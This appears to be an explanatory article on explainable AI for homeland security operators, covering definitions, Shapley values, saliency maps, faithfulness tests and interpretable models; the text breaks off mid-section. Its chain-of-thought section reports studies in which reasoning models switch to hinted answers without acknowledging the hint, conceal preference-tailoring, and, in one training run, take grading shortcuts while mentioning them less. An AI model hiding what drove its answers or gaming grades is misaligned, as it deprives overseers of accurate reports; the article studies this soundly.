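# When AI outputs need explaining, and whether explanations help operators in homeland security

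## What does it mean for an operator to understand an AI result?

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that aims to help people understand why a system produced a particular result. Homeland security agencies have a practical interest in it because they use AI to compare faces, flag objects in luggage, rank cyber alerts and summarise reports, and a person usually makes the final decision. At an airport checkpoint, for example, detection software draws a red frame around an object in an X-ray image, and a screening officer must decide whether to open the bag. The officer can see where the software has raised an alarm, but cannot tell whether it reacted to the object's outline, its density or a charger lying across it, or how often such frames surround harmless objects.

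The officer is an operator, meaning a person who acts on an AI output in the course of a mission. Operators work under very different conditions. A screening officer typically has seconds per image and a queue waiting, but can settle a doubt by searching the bag. A border officer who gets a face-matching result decides whether to let a traveller through or send them for a longer inspection. That officer has a little more time, and can also look at the traveller, check the passport and ask questions. Incident handlers, who defend computer networks, choose which alerts to pursue and whether to cut a machine off from the network. They have minutes or hours, and logs to check. An intelligence analyst may have days to decide whether an AI-written summary belongs in an assessment. The analyst can go back to the source reports, but often has no such direct way to settle a doubt, and may never learn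 whether the judgement was right.

### Competing definitions

Explainability is the degree to which the people who use or review an AI result can understand how it came about. An explanation is information about why the system produced an output, which an operator gets with the output or on request. Officers may not understand a system's alarms even when each one comes with an explanation, and people can understand a simple enough system without any.

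The current international definition of explainability also depends on comprehension. In September 2025, ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published the technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It defines explainability as the property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Because the definition refers to a "given" audience, a system that its developers find explainable may not be explainable to a border officer.

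Usage elsewhere is looser. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles on user studies and noted that researchers often treat "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" as synonyms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps them apart. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary risk management framework of January 2023, transparency answers the question of what happened in the system, explainability answers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability answers why, and what the decision means to the user. For the red frame, the answers might run as follows:

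- What happened: the software, in a certain version, flagged one object in this bag at 9:14.
- How: it compared shapes and densities with patterns it had learned from images of prohibited items.
- What it means: the object looks enough like a prohibited item to deserve a second look, which is a good deal weaker than "this is a weapon".

NIST is revising the framework. The White House has asked it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which relates to these definitions.

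ISO and IEC put the reasons for a system's behaviour under explainability, whereas NIST puts the "why" under interpretability. The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification uses "interpretation" for the understanding a person reaches, whether or not anyone gave them an explanation. Nobles, in *Human Factors Engineering in Explainable AI* (2025), reports another usage, in which interpretability measures how well an explanation fits what its audience already knows. An agency that writes "interpretable" into a contract without defining it could therefore get a system that meets any one of several definitions.

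Nobles also cites the definition of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. Under this definition, a system should account for its past decisions, and users should also learn its strengths and limitations and get some idea of how it will behave in future. The second part may be the most useful to an operator. An officer who knows that the software has trouble with tangled cables can use that knowledge when screening the next bag.

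### Understanding in the moment and afterwards

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee report concerned mainly with military operations, distinguishes display transparency from explainability by time. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability provides the logic, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation after the fact. The committee expects people in fast-moving conditions to decide mostly from the live display. It expects explanations to help them mainly with later decisions, by improving their mental model, the working picture a person has of how a system behaves. When people have time to read and think, both can affect the decision at hand.

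One argument is that nobody absorbs a long explanation under a heavy workload, so explanations belong in the pauses, either before someone acts on a recommendation or in a review after the event. A screening officer would then study explanations of past alarms in training and rely on a clear display while working at the belt, while an analyst could read an explanation at the desk before deciding.

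The division is somewhat blurred, because one definition of transparency that the committee adopts already includes the operator's grasp of the system's "reasoning process". In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and others, which the committee cites in favour of display transparency, the live display showed an automated agent's reasoning. Participants then correctly used the agent's advice 11% more often and correctly rejected it 12% more often. So reasons can help in the moment, at least if they are short enough to take in. The National Academies also record the contrary view that operators under pressure have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI system, in which case all such information would have to be given in briefings and debriefings. The committee left the matter to further research.

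### NIST's four principles

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021; NIST report IR 8312) gives the most widely used account of what an explanation should be like.

Their first principle, Explanation, requires a system to deliver or contain evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. It sets no standard of quality, so a false or unintelligible explanation can still satisfy it. The authors include even sirens and coloured lights as possible formats, so the red frame would arguably qualify, since it shows the officer which part of the image set off the alarm.

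The Meaningful principle also requires that the intended recipient understand the explanation. What people find meaningful depends on their role and prior knowledge, and changes as they gain experience with a system. A new screening officer and one with ten years of experience may need different explanations from the same software.

Explanation Accuracy requires that an explanation correctly reflect why the system produced its output. Many researchers call this faithfulness, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks. An earlier NIST paper, *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (Phillips and Przybocki, 2020), illustrates the difference with a system that correctly identifies a car. If its explanation is that the object has two legs and three wings, anyone can see that something is wrong. If its explanation is that the object is the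 right size and has four wheels, the explanation is plausible, but it is still inaccurate if the system in fact matched the object to a car in its training images. An operator can't catch that kind of error by reading the explanation.

An explanation can also be accurate even when the decision it explains is wrong. The baggage software may flag a bag because it wrongly identified a hair dryer's motor as a threat, and an accurate explanation lets the officer see that mistake. This is more useful to the officer than a false explanation of a correct decision.

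The last principle, Knowledge Limits, is that a system operates only under the conditions for which it was designed and only when it reaches sufficient confidence. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier, which should report that it finds no bird if it is given a picture of an apple, and that the image is too poor to identify the species if the picture is of a blurred bird. The equivalent at a border would be face-matching software built for frontal photographs that alerts the officer instead of comparing two faces in profile.

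The principles of meaning and accuracy conflict. A complete account of a neural network's calculation would be accurate but useless to nearly everyone, while a short one leaves things out. Phillips and colleagues accept this, and point to the US weather service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which rightly omits the grounds for the warning because people need to act quickly. A less obvious difficulty is that people are poor judges of their own reasoning. The 2020 paper cites research in which people did not know which facial features they relied on to recognise someone. A border officer may therefore reject a faithful explanation of a face match because it differs from how the officer thinks recognition works.

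The ISO/IEC draft does not require an explanation to be faithful. It counts two kinds of information as explanations if they are put in terms people can understand. A rationale identifies what actually affected the system's decision, while a justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whatever the system did internally. "The object is a dense cylinder with wires attached" may justify opening the bag but have nothing to do with why the software drew the frame. A true justification may be enough for the officer to decide about this bag, but the officer needs the rationale to predict when the software will fail.

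The principles changed in substance between 2020 and 2021. In the biometrics paper, Phillips and Przybocki wanted evidence or reasons for every decision, and called the second principle "Interpretable". Their one-line statement of Explanation Accuracy only repeated the requirement that users find explanations understandable and acceptable, but their discussion made clear that they meant explanations should accurately reflect the system's reasoning. NIST's general draft of August 2020, as summarised in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020), fixed that wording but still called for reasons for all outputs. It also let a system operate if it was within its design conditions "or" had sufficient confidence, so either was enough.

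NIST then took public comments and held a workshop in January 2021. The final text, published that September, changes the "or" to "and", so a confident system operating outside its design conditions no longer qualifies. It also allows explanations to cover processes as well as outputs, and requires them to suit their "intended consumers" instead of individual users. Most importantly, NIST now accepts that not every AI system needs explanations, and offers the principles only for systems whose makers intend them to be explainable or whose users or regulators require them to be.

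### Explanations, scores and records

An explanation can cover one output (a local explanation) or the whole model (a global explanation). Phillips and colleagues show how the two are related using logistic regression, a simple statistical model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The list of weights is a global explanation because it applies to every case. Multiplying those weights by one case's values shows what drove that result, which is a local explanation. Large neural networks have no such short list, so engineers have to approximate both kinds of explanation.

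At the checkpoint, a local explanation would be that the cylinder in the left corner of the bag triggered this alarm. A global one would be that the detector responds strongly to dense, compact shapes and hardly at all to thin sheets. An officer can use the local explanation to decide whether to open the bag, and the global one to decide how far to trust the detector in general. An officer who has seen only local explanations may misunderstand how the detector works by generalizing from a few memorable cases.

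Software often shows operators other information that people loosely call explanation. Suppose a confidence score of 0.82 appears beside the red frame. It shows how strongly the system favours its answer, but gives no reason for that answer. Whether 0.82 also means that 82 in 100 such alarms are genuine depends on how well the developers have calibrated the score. NIST researchers have not always distinguished scores from reasons. In 2020, Phillips and Przybocki allowed that a confidence score could satisfy the Explanation principle for a voice-recognition system. In the 2021 text, confidence appears mainly under Knowledge Limits, where it fits better because a low score is grounds for withholding an answer.

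A performance figure describes many cases, not the one in front of the officer. If tests showed that nine in ten red frames surround harmless objects, the officer would have learned something important about red frames in general, but not what triggered this one. ISO and IEC's draft treats performance and limitations as part of transparency, which covers facts about a system that the right people should receive.

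An audit record preserves the image, the alarm, the software version, the officer's decision and the time. It may also contain an explanation. Phillips and Przybocki describe a company phone that unlocks by face recognition and stores an explanation for later security audits, but doesn't show it to the person using the phone. An agency could likewise keep a full account of every alarm while showing its officers only a red frame.

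### Who else needs an explanation

Operators are only one audience for explanations. Engineers who maintain a model want to know why it fails, and need technical detail that would only slow an officer down. Supervisors need to know whether a pattern of wrong alarms comes from the software, the officers or the way the two work together. Auditors, inspectors and courts review decisions afterwards, when they have plenty of time but the original image may be the only evidence. People affected by a decision, such as a traveller turned away after a failed face match, need enough information to contest it. The ISO/IEC specification lists about a dozen such parties, including the "AI subject".

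Phillips and Przybocki sort these needs by how quickly a person must respond and how much detail they need. A police officer using face recognition during a crime needs very little beyond the reason for a match or non-match. A detective building a case on that match needs enough to support an arrest. A jury needs to hear, in lay terms, how the system performs in similar and dissimilar situations. A convicted person preparing an appeal may want to examine the smallest details of the match.

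The need for an explanation also changes when something goes wrong. In another of their examples, a bank customer whose voice opens the account wants no explanation, but if the system refuses access, the same customer wants a detailed one just as fast.

The consultancy PwC, commenting on the August 2020 draft, objected that the audience's prior knowledge matters as much as time and detail, because people who know more need less detail. The engineering association IEEE complained that the draft's five categories of explanation, which included user benefit, societal acceptance and regulatory compliance, were circular and overlapping. The final text instead describes explanations by their purpose and style, and lists prior knowledge among the factors that determine what a person will find useful.

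An explanation that serves one audience can also harm other interests. Phillips and colleagues warn that a meaningful explanation may expose a system's vulnerabilities, and that several explanations together can reveal information that no single one would. In baggage screening, an account of which shapes set off the detector would help a passenger who wants to contest a search, but it would help a smuggler more.

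## How are explanations made, and do they show what the system did?

Most explanations operators see come from a second program that calculates or estimates what influenced a trained model's output. Tools that score files and network alerts usually list features with a number beside each. Image tools highlight regions of the image. Language models write their own prose explanations, which are easy to read but hard to check.

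### Shapley values and a malware score

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it moved the output. The best-known way to calculate the scores goes back to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. In AI, the inputs are treated as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised this use in 2017 under the name SHAP.

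Suppose a malware detector scores files from 0 to 1 using two features: whether the file is "packed", meaning its code is compressed or encrypted (A), and whether it contacts an unfamiliar server (B). The detector gives 0.10 with neither feature, 0.40 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.80 with both. (These numbers are invented.) The incident handler's file has both features, which leaves a rise of 0.70 to divide between them.

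A's contribution depends on when it is added. It raises the score from 0.10 to 0.40 if added first, and from 0.20 to 0.80 if added after B. A's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B, then A | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

A receives 0.45 and B receives 0.25, which add up to the 0.70 rise. Shapley values always add up to the total change, which is a large part of their appeal.

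The two numbers don't show that A and B matter mostly in combination. Alone, A would add 0.30 and B would add 0.10. The other 0.30 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it equally between them. A handler who takes the list to mean that the score would fall by 0.45 without the packing will expect 0.35, but the detector would give 0.20.

The list also doesn't show whether the score is right. A legitimate remote-support tool that is packed and contacts an unfamiliar server would get the same score of 0.80, with the same attributions of 0.45 and 0.25, because the attributions only describe how the detector reached its score. To judge whether the file is malicious, the handler needs other evidence, such as who signed the file, what it did when it ran, and how often the detector is wrong about packed software.

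Twenty features have over a million combinations, and real detectors may use hundreds of features, so general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate the values from a sample of combinations. TreeSHAP, a version for models built from decision trees, calculates the values exactly and quickly by following the branches of each tree.

Even exact Shapley values depend on how engineers define "without A", because the model needs a value for every feature. Engineers can fill the gap with values drawn at random from other files, but this may create combinations that no real file could have. Or they can use values typical of files that share the remaining features, but then a feature the model never uses may get credit because it tends to occur alongside one the model does use. Two teams can therefore calculate correct Shapley values for the same file and get different lists.

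### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, takes gradients at a late layer of the network, where each unit covers a broad patch of the image, so it produces smooth blobs instead of speckle. Engineers without access to a model's internals can block out one patch of the image at a time and record how much the score drops.

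A saliency map shows only where the model found something relevant. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) points out that it does not show what the model did with the information there. If a bright patch covers a laptop's hinge, the screening officer can't tell from the map whether the detector reacted to the hinge's density, its outline or a wire behind it.

### Similar cases and counterfactuals

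An example-based explanation shows past cases that resemble the present one. The software turns each case into a list of numbers, often taken from a late layer of the model, and retrieves the stored cases whose numbers are closest. An incident handler might see the current alert beside three earlier ones, two of which turned out to be intrusions. Those outcomes are useful in themselves, and a Shapley list or a saliency map doesn't provide them.

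However, lookalikes found by a separate model show nothing about how the detector reached its score. Lookalikes found using the detector's own layers show which cases it represents in similar ways, but not whether those cases shaped the output. A matching image is a faithful explanation only if the system decides by comparison, like the one in NIST's example that recognised a car by matching it to a training image.

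A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The usual method, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell set out in 2017, is to search for the smallest such change. If the malware detector raises an alert at 0.50, removing either the packing or the contact with the server would have prevented the alert, since the score would have been 0.20 without the packing and 0.40 without the contact. Both explanations are true, and the designer's rule for choosing between them determines which one the handler reads.

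Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation by making the change it describes and running the model again. But this tests only that change, and an attacker who sees the explanation learns what to alter to get a different output.

### Testing for faithfulness

All these methods can produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful, and projects to build explainable systems can easily confuse the two. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support* describes an Air Force-funded project whose case studies include cyber vulnerability assessment. It calls for explanations "aligned with human perception and expectations", but also states that current techniques "tend to be untrustworthy". If a model works differently from what people expect, aligning its explanations with those expectations would make them less faithful.

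Nobody can look up a neural network's true reasoning, so researchers test indirectly whether an explanation is faithful to it. In one test, they delete the inputs the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes more than when they delete other inputs. In the malware example, removing A lowers the score by 0.60 and removing B lowers it by 0.40, which agrees with the ranking in the Shapley list. Deletion is less reliable for images, because a photograph with a grey square over part of it is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the hidden part mattered.

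Another test randomises the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map stays the same when the weights are randomised, it can't be showing anything the model has learned. In their example, the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. They randomised deep networks, either cumulatively, layer by layer, or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from a normally trained model with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which had no real link between image and label to learn.

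*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that two well-known methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Such maps may do little more than trace the edges in a picture. An officer who saw one on an X-ray image would recognise, for example, the outline of a cylinder and probably find the map convincing, even though an untrained network would have produced much the same one.

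Later work narrowed this finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including one related to SHAP, did respond to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raised the more basic objection that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a sound method may highlight it for both a trained and an untrained model.

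To get round this, the 2021 researchers used images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did the plain version. This test also planted a known cause, which is probably the most convincing approach because the researcher knows in advance what a faithful explanation should show. It is less clear how far results from such simple images apply to images of a crowded suitcase.

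*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both randomisation tests to detectors, the type of model that draws the red frame at a checkpoint. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied weight randomisation to HiT, an image classifier designed so that people can trace its answers to patches of the image. The maps changed a great deal, and HiT's developers concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test does not establish this, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

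Good scores on automated tests do not mean a map is useful either. Müller found that such scores typically differ from the results of studies in which people use the maps.

### What language models write about their answers

An analyst who uses a language model to summarise reports can also read reasons for its answers. Many current models produce a long passage of working, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and the analyst can ask for reasons afterwards. The model generates both in the same way as the rest of its text, one word or part of a word at a time, so neither is a direct record of the computation.

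Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning shows what caused its answer by deliberately introducing a cause. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it had been obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint.

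There were 10,276 such switches. Another language model read the reasoning in each case and found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not strongly related to model size. The reasoning acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9% and the supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. The last two hints matter for intelligence work, where a model may well be given a senior analyst's view or its own previous draft.

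The percentages depend heavily on the method. When the same cases were classified a second way, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. Young adapted the design from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's test, probably in part because the hints were more explicit and the judge's criteria were broader. Comparisons between models in one test are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

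It also matters which text the operator sees. Using a cruder keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An operator who sees only the final answer would miss most of these admissions.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text has to leave out most of what goes on in a large network. In their tests of small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. But when they replaced those chains with three dots, the answer changed again in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so the text had evidently played some part in producing the answer.

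When models were given the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Repeated sampling made little difference when the hint was in hidden metadata or a visual mark.

This fairly corrects the claim that written reasoning plays no part in producing the answer, but it is less help to the analyst, who normally reads one rationale. If that rationale omits the factor that decided the answer, it is misleading whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete.

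How faithfully a model's reasoning reports an influence also depends on where the influence comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models cues about a user's preferences before the models answered questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cues came either in the user's message or through a tool, as a retrieved document would. Some cues stated the preference outright, and others left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history.

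Answers followed the preference about half the time. On all 15 models, the decision to tailor the answer appeared in the reasoning less often when the information came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. The two channels differed in how often tailoring was missing from the reasoning, and this gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four.

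The test concerned preferences rather than false reports, so it doesn't directly show how often a model would conceal its reliance on a doubtful source. It is still a warning for analysts, because most of the text their tools process comes from retrieved documents.

Even when a chain of thought mentions everything relevant, readers may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's importance by resampling. They stopped the model just before the step, let it finish 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer, then did the same from just after the step. The difference between the two counts is the step's "advantage".

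In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing. The second, which questioned the position of a point, raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged importance from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. A specially trained judge came close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but not when it was right. These were small models solving mathematics problems, so the figures may not hold for the systems analysts use.

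*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question, its step-by-step reasoning usually stayed much the same and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly.

Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or getting a good grade without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while references to them in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's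 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

In a comparable run without visible reasoning to penalise, such references stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An agency that required reasoning to contain nothing suspicious could end up with a model that takes the same shortcuts without mentioning them.

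Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes, without asking whether it describes the model's true reasoning. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that draws a random number. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts the model gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, which supports the explanation that the names had misled it.

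They then asked whether three tools that read a model's internal activity would help another AI system predict the effect of such edits. None helped, although all three had been useful in earlier tests on models with deliberately implanted quirks. The researchers also checked one tool's output for statements that the feature in question caused the behaviour, and found them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

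As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who can run the model can edit the input and see how the output changes. An analyst who suspects that one dubious report strongly influenced a summary can remove it and generate the summary several more times. This takes longer than asking the model why it wrote what it did, but gives better evidence of the report's influence.

### Models that people can read directly

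Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models rather than explanations of black boxes. In Rudin's view, an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, and an agency could use it instead. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the operator can't tell which cases those are.

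Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least where each feature has a meaning of its own. The main example is a list of three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences. It predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

A malware detector of this sort might give three points for packed code, two for an unfamiliar server and one for a missing signature, and raise an alert at five. The handler can see why any file triggered an alert and can dispute a single entry. The explanation is the calculation itself, so it is faithful to what the system did. The points may still be badly chosen, and a table with 300 entries would be too long to read in practice.

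The usual reply is that images and text rarely allow models of this kind. Unlike "packed", the brightness of one pixel means nothing on its own, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Neural networks do well on such data because they build their own features over many layers, but people struggle to interpret those features. Rudin's group has responded with networks that compare parts of an image with typical parts learned in training. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* takes a related approach, tracing answers to patches of the image. Both make the final step easier to follow, but the layers that turn a patch into numbers remain just as hard to interpret.

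Rudin's advice is easiest to follow in cyber defence, because many tools there already work with named features. For face matching, X-ray images and summaries of reports, agencies will mostly have to rely on explanations that need testing.

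## When does an AI output need an explanation?

Explanations take time for engineers to build and test, and more time whenever an operator stops to read one, so it matters which outputs need them. NIST accepts that some AI systems don't need to give any, but leaves that decision to makers, users and regulators. Philosophers and computer scientists have suggested several ways to decide, and they disagree mainly about whether good test results can take the place of an explanation.

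### Problems that nobody can fully specify

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two situations in which an explanation is unnecessary. Either a bad result has no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite occasional errors. The paper's examples include machines that sort mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance systems. An error in collision avoidance could kill hundreds of people, so on this view high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

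The need for an explanation comes from what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness, meaning that the designers could not write down everything they wanted from the system. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. A forecast that passengers will queue for 20 to 35 minutes is uncertain in the same way, and the range gives a shift manager most of the information they need. The specification for baggage screening is incomplete because nobody can list every way of hiding a blade in a suitcase, let alone test them all.

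They expect such gaps in four areas besides safety. Fairness may be too abstract to encode fully. Two clear goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways nobody has worked out. Scientists can't specify in advance the knowledge they hope to gain. And a system may be built to optimize a stand-in for the real goal. For example, a tool that learns to rank cyber alerts from handlers' past choices about which to investigate will also learn the handlers' bad habits. In all five areas, an explanation may expose a problem that test scores miss.

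The exemption for well-validated systems is harder to claim in security than in mail sorting, because smugglers and hackers adapt to detectors. A system that deserved trust last year may not deserve it now, even if its software hasn't changed. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe explanation as only one way to make gaps visible. An agency might learn as much by opening a random sample of the bags its detector passed.

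### Can accuracy take the place of reasons?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they plausibly believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. Such cases support the view that proven results matter more than explanations, which *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) attributes to the philosopher Alex John London, among others. London argued in 2019 that when people know little about underlying causes, choosing an explainable model over a more accurate one can harm patients, because doctors will miss diseases they could have caught.

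Both sides of this debate cite a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that the model, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthmatics in the hospital records did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent home asthmatics who badly needed treatment. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma.

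Defenders of opaque models answer that the network correctly estimated the risk of death under normal care, and that the hospital should have tested it for the decision it meant to make. That is fair, but someone has to suspect a problem before designing a test to reveal it, and a readable model makes this one easier to suspect.

Security agencies would also struggle to produce the proof of performance that London accepts in place of an explanation. Doctors usually find out whether a patient had cancer, but screeners at a checkpoint seldom find out about a weapon they missed. Agencies can plant test items in bags, but this tests the detector only against tricks the testers thought of.

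Buijsman objects instead that an accurate tool does not guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, then saw an 86% accurate system's answer and could change their own. They scored 55.5% on their own and 53.9% with help, because they kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements. Dell'Acqua (2022) found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those with an 85% accurate system judged job candidates worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

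These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would provide what is missing. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds, such as feature scores and counterfactuals, have made little or no difference to people's performance in experiments. Buijsman replies that these explanations also left people no better at predicting the system, so the experiments probably didn't test the effect of real understanding. This may well be right, but an agency can only buy methods that exist. Buijsman also grants that if an opaque system still leads to better final decisions, its results give no grounds for objecting to it.

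The case for explanation is stronger when someone disputes a decision. An agency can answer a complaint about wrong or missing data by showing the data, but to answer a complaint about the reasoning, it has to know what the reasoning was. Engineers can sometimes work out the cause of an error without an explanation. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, it was easy to guess that the moon's shape and colour had misled it. Subtler errors are harder to trace, and even engineers who know the cause may only be able to fix the error by retraining the model on different data.

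Buijsman adds arguments that don't depend on outcomes. Vredenburgh (2022), for example, holds that people have a right to the information they need to navigate a system of rules and challenge its mistakes. A traveller has an interest in that information even if the system is nearly always right. General information about a system's purpose, accuracy and biases partly meets that interest, but doesn't help the traveller dispute a particular result.

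### The decision matters more than the technology

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that requiring explanations from AI just because it is AI is a mistake. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation if she hits her brother but not if she suddenly starts dancing, and nobody would conclude from the first case that children must be able to explain everything they do. A bank that refuses a loan likewise owes reasons whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision.

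Many useful systems therefore need no explanation. When a bank's fraud detector flags a payment, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the purchase, which is a brief inconvenience. Robbins also discusses software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human call-takers, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that it cannot cause harm, because a call-taker who gets no alert is no worse off than before.

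A footnote in the same paper weakens that claim by raising the possibility that call-takers may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software finds one. The same could happen in baggage screening, where the detector draws no frame on many images. An officer used to the frames might look less carefully at images without them, and explaining only the alarms would not prevent this.

Robbins also sets out a dilemma. An explanation is useful only if someone can tell whether its reasons are acceptable. But if people already know which reasons are acceptable, they can program those directly and don't need machine learning. The second claim is too strong, because recognising a bad reason takes much less knowledge than listing all the good ones. An officer can see that a tangled charger cable is a poor reason to suspect a bag without being able to write a program that finds guns. The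 dilemma is stronger where nobody knows what counts as a good reason, as when a diagnostic system relies on a patient's exact eye colour.

Robbins is more persuasive on correct decisions made for unacceptable reasons. An algorithm might label someone dangerous because of race, and if the person is in fact dangerous, any accuracy test would count the label as correct. Krishnan (2020), whom Buijsman discusses, replies that agencies can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups, without explaining any individual result. That works for the system as a whole, but it doesn't establish why the system labeled a particular person dangerous.

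### Results the operator can check

In a later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) divided AI outputs by whether anyone can verify them. If an algorithm classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can order a biopsy, and after that the edge pattern behind the classification hardly matters. Robbins says the same of face recognition, because an officer can look at the person's face and check their ID. Knowing the features behind a match might interest a researcher but would not give the officer any more control.

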